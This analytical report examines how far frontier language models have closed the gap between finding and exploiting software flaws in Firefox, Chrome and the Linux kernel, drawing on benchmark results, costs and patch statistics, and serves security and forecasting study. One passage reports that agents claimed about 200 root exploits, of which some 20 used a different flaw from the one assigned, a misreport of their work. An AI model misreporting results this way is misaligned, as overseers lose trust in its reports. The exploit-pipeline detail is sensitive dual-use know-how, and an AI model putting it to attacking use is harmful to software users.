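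### The same two models on two kinds of flaw

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the type of flaw can affect a comparison between models. Suppose a weaker model finds 50% of flaws and a stronger one finds 70%, whether the flaw is in a website or a browser. Each percentage for a later step covers only the cases where the model completed the earlier steps.

| Flaw | Step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
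|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Find the missing permission check | 50% | 70% |
| | Send a request that exploits it | 90% | 95% |
| | **Whole attack** | **45%** | **67%** |
| Browser | Find the memory error | 50% | 70% |
| | Trigger it | 60% | 90% |
| | Gain a first primitive | 40% | 90% |
| | Escape the internal sandbox | 5% | 60% |
| | Run its own code | 50% | 85% |
| | **Whole attack** | **0.3%** | **29%** |

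The stronger model succeeds 1.5 times as often on the website and almost 100 times as often on the browser. Without the browser's sandbox, the weaker model would succeed 6% of the time and the stronger one 48%, or eight times as often. Lee and Brumley saw a smaller effect of this kind inside V8, where weaker models did better on self-contained WebAssembly flaws than on compiler flaws.

When a flaw is simple to exploit, false findings are also easier to remove. A model can test for a missing permission check by sending a request that should be blocked to a test copy of the software and checking whether it succeeds. Requiring that proof would discard few real findings, even from a weaker model. An attacker could therefore use a cheap model that makes many bad guesses, as long as the model can test each one.

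### Which systems get no protection

Address randomisation, stack canaries and the V8 sandbox do not protect a website that fails to check permissions, a smart contract whose own rules let a stranger withdraw money, or AI-agent software that passes outside text into a command or a file operation. A sandbox around the whole program can limit the damage from an injected command, but it would not have protected a Lunary user's project, because the server needs database access to do its normal job.

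These systems rely mainly on attackers not finding the flaw. BountyBench, AgentXploit-Bench and SCONE-bench all supplied source code, which is often public for smart contracts and open-source projects. Keeping a website's code private makes the flaw harder for outsiders to find, but they may still notice it by sending the site different requests.

Some companies also put a filter in front of a website to block requests that resemble known attacks. Liang and colleagues checked seven of their successful attacks against ten common filter rules, and three matched none of the rules. The rules match suspicious text such as commands and file paths. A request to delete someone else's project may contain neither, and can look exactly like a request from the project's owner.

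## How the gap changed as models grew stronger

Unlike many web flaws, memory flaws take a lot of work to exploit after they are found. For memory flaws, the gap between finding and exploiting changed quickly in 2026. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the company's best model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In November, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The two companies used different software and counted different things, so the most useful comparisons come from successive models attempting the same or nearly the same task.

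### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Firefox work began as a search for flaws, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old flaws in the browser. It did well, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find unknown ones in the current version. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. While the researchers checked and filed that report, the model found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

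By the end, the model had gone through nearly 6,000 files, and the team had sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

The researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found. A successful exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one, but they doubted that the gap would last very long.

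A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the same experiment with Mythos Preview. The model produced 181 working exploits from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In 29 more cases, it gained control of a register, a small store for values the processor is using, but did not finish an exploit.

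### Successful runs and exploited flaws

The increase from two exploits to 181 counts successful runs, not distinct flaws, so it doesn't mean the stronger model could exploit ninety times as many flaws. The Firefox project produced 112 reports in total, so some of the 181 exploits must have used the same flaw. A model that can exploit one easy flaw every time will succeed in many runs even if it fails on every other flaw.

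Mythos Preview's successes seem to have followed that pattern. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, reportedly gives a 4.4% rate of full code execution without the two easiest flaws. At that rate, several hundred attempts would produce between 10 and 40 exploits, so those two flaws probably account for most of the 181.

The headline result is still true, but it mainly reflects two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit both routinely, which matters because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. On the other flaws, it succeeded about once in 23 attempts. That may still be better than Opus 4.6, which succeeded only twice in total, possibly on the same easy flaws.

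ExploitGym gives a better estimate of the average improvement because each model tried each flaw once. With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6.

### Crashes across a thousand projects

In both of those tests, the model started from a known flaw. Another of Anthropic's internal tests covers both finding flaws and exploiting them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the company runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It then grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program runs.

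Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first tier in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100, and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers, at least twice as many as either older model, and a handful in the next two. It also took full control of ten programs, while neither older model took full control of any. As in ExploitBench, its lead was larger for full control than for basic crashes.

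Ten programs is still less than 2% of about 600 crashes. Many of those crashes may be impossible to exploit, and the model made only one attempt at each entry point. But Mythos Preview also failed to build a working exploit for at least one serious flaw that Anthropic examined closely. The flaw was in software that runs virtual machines, which cloud companies use to keep customers apart, and it let a hostile virtual machine write to the host's memory. In April 2026, the strongest model still found far more flaws than it could exploit when nobody had chosen the flaws for it.

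### Three runs on Linux

OpenAI has run a similar search on the Linux kernel three times, each time with a newer model. It looked for local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer uses a flaw to become root. Unlike the Multipath TCP attack, these exploits do not let a stranger in from the internet.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports the June result of 24 root exploits from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The July figures come from ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, and the October figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The costs are what the work would have cost at OpenAI's public prices.

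| Run | Model | Root exploits | Cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October | Unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

Between July and October, the number of exploits grew by a factor of 5.7, while spending and the number of exploits per dollar each grew by a factor of 2.4. The bigger budget therefore accounts for about as much of the growth as all other factors combined, which may include improvements to the software around the model.

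The comparison may also understate the newer model's ability. Each extra dollar in a budget usually yields less, because the easiest flaws turn up first. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) adds that the October model worked on a kernel that had undergone three more months of hardening, which had probably removed some of the easier flaws.

### From 2,308 candidates to 948 exploited flaws

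For October, OpenAI published results for each stage, so finding flaws can be separated from exploiting them. The figures below come from Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026).

| Stage | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which code to read | 5,034 targets, about 7% of the kernel | $3,426 |
| Look for flaws | 2,308 candidate findings | $316,549 |
| Reproduce them | 1,724 reproduced flaws | $73,330 |
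| Filter by likely use | 1,238 candidates for root access, 313 for leaking information | Not reported |
| Build exploits | 1,169 root exploits, 291 working leaks | $775,929 |
| Group exploits by flaw | 948 distinct flaws with a root exploit | Not reported |

To reproduce a finding, an agent wrote a proof of concept and ran it on an isolated copy of Linux with extra memory checks. It revised the input until it worked or the agent ran out of attempts. This confirmed 75% of the candidates. Of the remaining 584, only 3.1%, or about 18, were based on an impossible assumption, according to Spider's Web. Others needed privileges that an ordinary user lacks, or conditions that were hard to recreate in the time allowed. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls all 584 false positives, which is too harsh given these other causes.

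The exploit stage ran against an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard defences on, including address randomisation. The model produced exploits for 1,169 of 1,238 candidates (94%), but that rate is raised by the filter, which had already removed less promising flaws. Dividing the 948 distinct flaws by all 1,724 reproduced ones gives 55%. That is probably too low, since several of the 1,724 may be versions of the same flaw and some were useful only for leaks. The true rate is probably between the two.

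Both figures are far above earlier results. In May, Mythos Preview exploited only 12 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws (6%), even with the defences off. The tests differ in important ways. ExploitGym set a two-hour limit and chose the flaws, while OpenAI's agents worked on flaws that the same model had found and understood. But a difference this large is hard to explain by the setup alone.

Exploiting flaws was also less expensive relative to finding them. The first three stages cost about $393,000, or $228 for each reproduced flaw. Work on the root candidates cost about $691,000, or $729 for each distinct flaw exploited. An exploit therefore cost about three times as much as a reproduced flaw, compared with Anthropic's estimate of ten times for Firefox in March. The comparison is rough because the companies, programs and models all differ. It probably favours the Firefox result, because those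 exploits did not have to get past a full set of defences.

### How far to trust OpenAI's count

The agents' reports of success were not always right. In an earlier run, they claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Agents in ExploitGym had also often used a flaw other than the assigned one.

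TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarks that OpenAI's account reads like "guerilla marketing" for a model OpenAI has not named. Some outside evidence supports the claim that the flaws are real, since about 400 of the 948 already had fixes or were under public discussion by the end of OpenAI's analysis. The evidence for how well the exploits work still comes from OpenAI's account.

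Training data is a smaller concern here than it was for ExploitBench, because few of these flaws can have been in it. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers also found ten techniques that were new both to them and to the outside specialists in kernel exploits they consulted. The sample is the same size as July's total, so the techniques may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer model.

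### Did the models find more or exploit more?

A total such as 948 is the product of three numbers:

exploited flaws = candidates × share reproduced × share exploited

The total for October is about 948 (2,308 × 0.747 × 0.55). A model could raise it by finding more flaws, spending less time on false ones or exploiting more of those it confirms, but only the last narrows the gap between finding and exploiting.

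The reported July result includes a total and a cost but no figures for the individual stages. The last two rows of this table use invented stage figures to show two very different ways to reach July's total of 166.

| | Candidates | Reproduced | Exploited | Share of reproduced flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, as reported | 2,308 | 1,724 | 948 | 55% |
| July, if Sol was worse only at finding | 404 | 302 | 166 | 55% |
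| July, if Sol was worse only at exploiting | 2,308 | 1,724 | 166 | 10% |

The gap would not have changed between July and October if the second row were right, and most of it would have disappeared if the third were right. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't narrow it down further from the totals.

In June, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of issues in the kernel and automatically produced proofs of concept for a subset of them, comprising 24 root exploits and 8 information leaks. If "hundreds" means at least 200, that subset is at most 16% of the issues. OpenAI does not say how many of the issues were real or how many the model tried to exploit, so this figure is not a conversion rate. Still, it suggests that in June the model had much more trouble proving and exploiting flaws than suspecting them. By October, three-quarters of the candidates were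 proven, and more than half of those were exploited.

### What extra computing power bought in Chrome

The same model can also stall or finish depending on how much computing power it uses. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technical officer, describes a test in which he gave V8's source code to GPT-5.6 Sol at two settings, Medium and Ultra, and to Grok 4.5. The models could study V8's recent security fixes, and their task followed the same order as ExploitBench.

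Sol Ultra finished in three days and cost $1,597. It delegated about 70% of the work to 74 sub-agents, which were copies of the model at the same setting. Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 both leaked addresses but could not read and write memory outside the V8 sandbox. Pedhapati ended their runs because they had stopped making progress.

Three months earlier he had tried something similar with Opus 4.6, which lost track of its work, guessed instead of checking, and needed his help when it got stuck. Sol Ultra needed only a few nudges. It usually dropped an idea once the evidence went against it, and it could resume from its own notes after its working memory filled up. These are general skills for managing long projects, and better coaching had already helped GPT-5.5 with some of the same problems on ExploitBench.

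The comparison between settings is weak because each model apparently had one run, and the two that failed used only about a fifth as many tokens as Sol Ultra. Sol Medium might have succeeded with more time, although Pedhapati says it kept returning to approaches that had already failed. The target was also easier than a complete browser. The attack he describes does not include escaping the sandbox around Chrome's page process, a step that required two more flaws in Anthropic's October chain.

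Pedhapati concludes that exploit development is "largely a solved problem" for anyone with enough computing power and a somewhat stronger model. OpenAI is more cautious in its system card for GPT-5.6, reporting that Sol could find flaws and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The two accounts are compatible because Pedhapati's run started from flaws that the developers had already fixed, included some human help and did not escape the browser's outer sandbox.

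### Epoch AI's assessment of the Mythos claims

The figures for Firefox and Linux come from companies describing their own models. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI compared Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview with the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

To measure exploiting, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older tests were too easy to separate strong models. The index supports Anthropic's claim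 of a large jump, although many of its scores come from the models' developers.

No test of finding flaws was hard enough to show whether Mythos Preview was a large advance. Epoch AI suspects that scores on CyberGym are close to their practical maximum, partly because about 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The number of serious flaws that companies reported rose sharply after the model's release, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

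Epoch AI therefore thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from making fewer false reports and better judging which flaws matter. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence of better judgement. Expert contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The curl team had disagreed with the model far more often.

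Epoch AI also points out that a model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so better exploiting leads to fewer false reports. Some apparent progress in finding flaws may therefore be progress in exploiting them. Even a defender who uses a model only to find flaws benefits from its skill at exploiting them.

### Where the strongest models still fail

ExploitGym's raw scores understate how close models are to the maximum possible score. The test's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws were exploitable with the defences off. If 65% were exploitable, or about 584 flaws, Opus 4.6 exploited 3% of those and Mythos Preview 27%. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, which would be 65% of the exploitable flaws. By this estimate, models went from exploiting almost none of the exploitable flaws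 in this fixed set of tasks to about two-thirds in seven months.

The stronger models do less well on harder tasks. Astra scored 39% on recent V8 flaws with the defences on. In CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular, a model must carry out a whole operation. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's figures of 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview took it over in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so by June. These last two tests involve many steps besides writing exploits, so their results don't show which step was the obstacle.

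A harder target does not always make exploits much more expensive. OpenAI also ran its October system on a version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on a hardened Linux kernel with fewer ways in. In 112 hours, the system produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, only a fifth more than on ordinary Linux. Google had accepted 26 root exploits for unknown flaws from all participants in 2026. It had not accepted OpenAI's 21 when OpenAI published its results, and a run with a larger budget might soon have used up the remaining flaws. Hardening seems to have reduced the supply of usable flaws more than it raised the cost of exploiting each one.

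### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027. A company can offer such a model widely and still filter customers' requests. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so the abilities of open-weight models matter more for judging what an unsupervised attacker could do.

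The evidence suggests a minimum for how far open-weight models lag in exploiting memory flaws, but no maximum. In ExploitGym in May, GLM 5.1 exploited about a quarter as many flaws as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. In Hacktron's php2shell test in October, three newer open-weight models, apparently given one attempt each, failed a task that GPT-5.6 Sol completed. OpenAI had been using Sol on Linux since at least July, so the open-weight models seem to have been more than three months behind on that task.

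Spending more on computing power may not close the gap between weaker and stronger models. Sol Ultra's success in Chrome suggests that computing power matters a great deal, but the most expensive of the three open-weight runs on php2shell never got past the first step. A model apparently needs a certain level of skill before more computing power helps it finish.

The lag is probably smaller at the earlier stages and on simpler flaws, judging by how open-weight models did in AISLE's spotting test and on BountyBench's web flaws.

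The gap between finding and exploiting flaws has therefore nearly closed for the strongest models working on a standard Linux system with a large budget. It remains wide for open-weight models on memory flaws, and for most models on targets that need a long exploit chain. But according to Help Net Security, OpenAI predicts that within a few years "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed."

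## Whether finding flaws is enough for defenders

The hopeful argument about the gap between finding and exploiting flaws has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders can fix a flaw without building an exploit for it.
2. Attackers need a working exploit.
3. Weaker models can find flaws, even if they can exploit few of them.
4. Therefore, defenders with weaker models can hold off attackers with stronger ones.

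Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that defenders will fix the flaws attackers would use before attackers use them. Most of the difficulty in 2026 was in fixing those flaws in time.

### Fixing flaws without exploits

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether machines could repair software. Unlike DARPA's 2016 contest, it did not require them to build exploits against each other's programs. In the final, seven systems that used language models worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, usually by causing a crash. It earned three to six for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working,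 and none for an exploit.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, or 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. The average repair took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 found and 11 repaired, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and 12.

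Three systems repaired flaws in a networking program called shadowsocks without having an input that triggered those flaws. One function contained the same mistake in five places, so a system that understood one instance could fix the others.

Repairs often passed automatic checks without being correct. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working proof of concept for each planted flaw. One agent's repairs passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of those repairs. The other agent's repairs passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26. Some repairs stopped the crash without correcting the mistake that caused it, so an attacker could still reach the flaw another way. One repair made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of shapes. Among the finalists, about 84% of the winning team's repairs were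 correct, but two other teams were right less than a third of the time.

The contest was also easier than ordinary maintenance. The organisers supplied ready-made ways to feed input into each program, and a standard random-testing tool with no language model could find 34 of the 63 flaws. Still, the results support the first premise, that a defender has to understand a flaw to repair it but doesn't have to exploit it.

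### Why defenders still want exploits

A defender who finds 2,000 flaws, rather than just one, has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is urgent. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI searched the Linux kernel in October, it had less trouble finding flaws than working out which findings were real, which security boundary each one crossed and which the kernel's developers should see first.

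Without an exploit, severity is largely a matter of judgement, and models seem to exaggerate it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Carlini and colleagues found much less disagreement between Mythos Preview and the contractors Anthropic had hired. Maintainers may know better than models or contractors how people use their software.

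Exploits also help persuade maintainers, who receive many false or trivial reports, that a flaw is real and serious. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to identify websites. Anthropic says an attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. A maintainer might put off dealing with a report of a certificate-checking error, but would find a working exploit hard to ignore.

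People can also fix a serious flaw without realising how serious it is. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Dan Lorenc, head of the software company Chainguard, says this happened with a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. By his account, the person who reported the flaw thought it was an ordinary bug, and the fix was public before anyone understood the danger. An exploit would have shown that users needed to install the fix immediately.

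### Judging exploitability without an exploit

Building an exploit for every flaw takes a lot of work, so a defender might ask a model to judge from the code whether an attacker could use the flaw. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this for flaws in libraries, the code written by other people that most software relies on. When someone announces a flaw in a library, every project that uses the library gets a warning, but many projects never run the faulty part.

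The test has 75 cases from 35 real projects. In each case, the model gets a project's source code and the catalogue number of a flaw in one of its libraries. It has ten minutes to look up the flaw, study the code and decide whether the flaw affects the project. Security experts had decided that the flaw affected the project in only 22 cases. In 38 of the others, the project had no way to reach the faulty code.

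The table shows averages over three runs. "Affected projects caught" is the share of the 22 that the model identified, and "correct warnings" is the share of its warnings that were right.

| Model or tool | Correct answers | Affected projects caught | Correct warnings | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 89% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 88% | 76% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 84% | 68% | 78% | $0.10 |
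| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 68% | 75% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 53% | 79% | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 76% | 68% | $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 67% | 75% | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 41% | 63% | $0.03 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 71% | 55% | 75% | $0.04 |
| OSV-Scanner (no language model) | 33% | 77% | 27% | Not reported |

The weaker models came much closer to the strongest here than they did at building exploits. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, was within five percentage points of GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost. In ExploitGym, GLM 5.1 built four exploits, while GPT-5.5 built 120. Every model gave far more correct answers than OSV-Scanner, a conventional tool that mostly matches the names and versions of libraries.

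The first column makes the models at the bottom look better than they are, though. Because most of the projects were safe, a program that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time without finding a single affected project. The second column matters more to a defender, since a missed flaw stays in the software while a false warning only wastes time. GLM 5.1 missed about a third of the affected projects, and Opus 4.6 missed about an eighth.

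All nine models did worse when they also had to give the right reason why a project was safe. The reason matters in practice, since a project that is safe only because a feature is off becomes vulnerable if someone turns it back on.

The experts also judged the projects by reading code, and nobody tried to attack them. The test therefore measures how often models agree with experts, and Dullien's examples show that experts can wrongly dismiss a flaw. With only 22 affected projects, one extra miss changes a model's score by almost five points.

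### How much the need for an exploit protects

Attackers do need an exploit, but for many flaws this hardly slows them down. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in add-ons for WordPress. Website flaws can often be exploited with a single request, so the need for an exploit gives defenders little protection in the kind of software attackers exploited most.

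Another example, in November, was a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. On some systems the program accepted passwords it should have refused, so an attacker didn't have to corrupt memory or escape a sandbox. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that several groups were soon exploiting the flaw, and that the US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

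For harder flaws, needing an exploit mainly raises an attacker's costs, which are falling. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000, and TyphoonPWN $70,000, for a Linux exploit that gives an ordinary account root access. OpenAI's October exploits cost about $1,280 each. Contest prizes are only a rough guide to what an exploit costs to build, but the gap suggests that an attacker with a similar model could save a great deal. Hackaday notes that an exploit of this kind gives full control of a machine when paired with even a basic flaw that lets the attacker in.

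### Whether weaker models find enough

The AI Cyber Challenge somewhat supports the premise that weaker models can find flaws. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, avoided the most advanced reasoning models and divided the work into small tasks that mid-range models could manage. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress what Mythos Preview adds, also says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

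A defender's model can find many flaws and still miss others. Those flaws stay in the software, and a stronger model may find them later. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A longer or more expensive search may explain part of the difference, but many of the 271 flaws were probably still in the browser after Opus 4.6 had finished. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have searched for them too.

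The weaker model's work was still useful, since each flaw it found was one fewer for attackers to use. But the third premise would support the conclusion only if weaker models found nearly every flaw a stronger attacker could use, and the Firefox figures suggest they don't.

### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had reported 23,019 findings in them. That number was the model's own estimate, though news reports often described the findings as flaws.

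The estimate seems to have been fairly good for the most serious findings. The model rated 6,202 findings high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real and 1,094 (62%) as being as serious as the model had rated them. False findings were a smaller problem than in many other searches.

Far fewer findings led to a fix. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had patches. Garrity found that by late July, 126 of the 23,019 findings had published entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The table follows Anthropic's public ledger from September to November, using Garrity's figures for September and those from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) for November.

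| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the findings, but that percentage is a poor measure of how maintainers responded, because most of the findings never reached them. Maintainers received roughly 5,080 findings that Anthropic has not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and about 4% of those are marked as fixed. Many were recent, and some were probably not real flaws, since Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

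The ledger probably misses some fixes too. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, about twice the ledger's count, and the company says developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Even 421 fixes would be under 2% of the findings claimed at the time. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks the data should not be taken on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the small number of patches "weird" and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release details.

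People's time seems to be the main constraint. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already asked it to send reports more slowly. Sending them unchecked reports leaves the checking to them. Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. He confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

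Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code have moved much faster. According to Anthropic, users of its tool Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7. That is almost ten times as many as were marked fixed in the Glasswing ledger after seven months, even though Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025.

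These figures are the best support for the argument that finding flaws is enough for defenders, but they also show that it fails when there are too few people to fix the flaws. A company with engineers ready to make repairs can get a great deal of protection from a weaker model, while a project with one overworked volunteer may get very little from even the strongest.

### How quickly Linux flaws got fixed

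OpenAI scanned and analyzed the Linux kernel in about ten days. By the end, 61 of the 948 flaws with root exploits had fixes in the main version of the kernel, 43 had fixes waiting to go in, and people were publicly discussing another 299. The other 545, or 57%, had no public sign of a fix.

Infobae and TechRadar both report that Linux developers had made the 61 fixes on their own. The number therefore mostly shows how often other people had found the same flaws, not how quickly the developers respond to OpenAI's reports. OpenAI has since sent hundreds of reports with suggested patches, which the developers must review before they accept them, and there are no figures on how quickly they are doing so.

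A fix in the main version of Linux also has to reach people's computers. The kernel's developers fixed the Multipath TCP flaw in mid-October, but Hackaday reports that Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Large companies can add further delay. In the TechTarget article, Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with this problem, so the estimate is not neutral.

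### What low exploitation does and does not show

So far, attackers seem to have used only a few of the many flaws that AI is finding, even though most remain unfixed. Garrity checked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI against VulnCheck's records of real attacks and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Only one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws was known to have been exploited.

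The overall figure for the half-year was 1.4%, and Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others. The evidence for this is thin, because with only 14 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1.4% is also a slightly different measure. It is the number of flaws that attackers were first seen using, including old ones, divided by the number newly published.

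A better sign is that early attacks did not increase with the number of published flaws, which rose 45% from the previous half-year. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. This is good evidence that the additional flaws did not immediately cause many more attacks. Attackers may lack the time or skill to use them, or may already have all the flaws they need.

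It is too early to conclude that most of the flaws found with AI will stay unused. For flaws that attackers began using in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to first use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the flaws found with AI had been public for less than 80 days when Garrity counted them.

The count of 1,061 flaws also includes only those that defenders found and published, so it leaves out any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. In the same half-year, attackers began using 23% of the exploited flaws, or about 116, on or before the day of publication. Nobody knows how many of those the attackers had found with AI.

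Attack counts also miss any attack that nobody notices. VulnCheck runs vulnerable servers as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. The US government's list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61. That list gained about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, and Hackaday suggests using it to decide what to patch first. This is reasonable advice for a busy administrator, but a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe.

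During most of this period, few people outside selected organisations could use the strongest models without filters, so the low level of exploitation does not show what will happen when attackers have models of similar strength.

### A simple model of the race

A short formula combines the premises of the argument with the step it leaves out:

usable flaws = N × a × e × (1 − d)

*N* is the number of flaws in a piece of software, *a* is the chance that an attacker finds any given flaw, *e* is the chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw after finding it, and *d* is the chance that the defender has found and fixed it first. The result is the average number of flaws the attacker can use.

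The numbers in this example are invented. The attacker finds 90% of 100 flaws, and the defender fixes 60% in time.

| | Attacker exploits few flaws | Attacker exploits half | Defender catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the software (*N*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker finds (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacker can exploit (*e*) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defender fixes first (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.984 |
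| **Usable flaws** | **0.72** | **18** | **0.72** |

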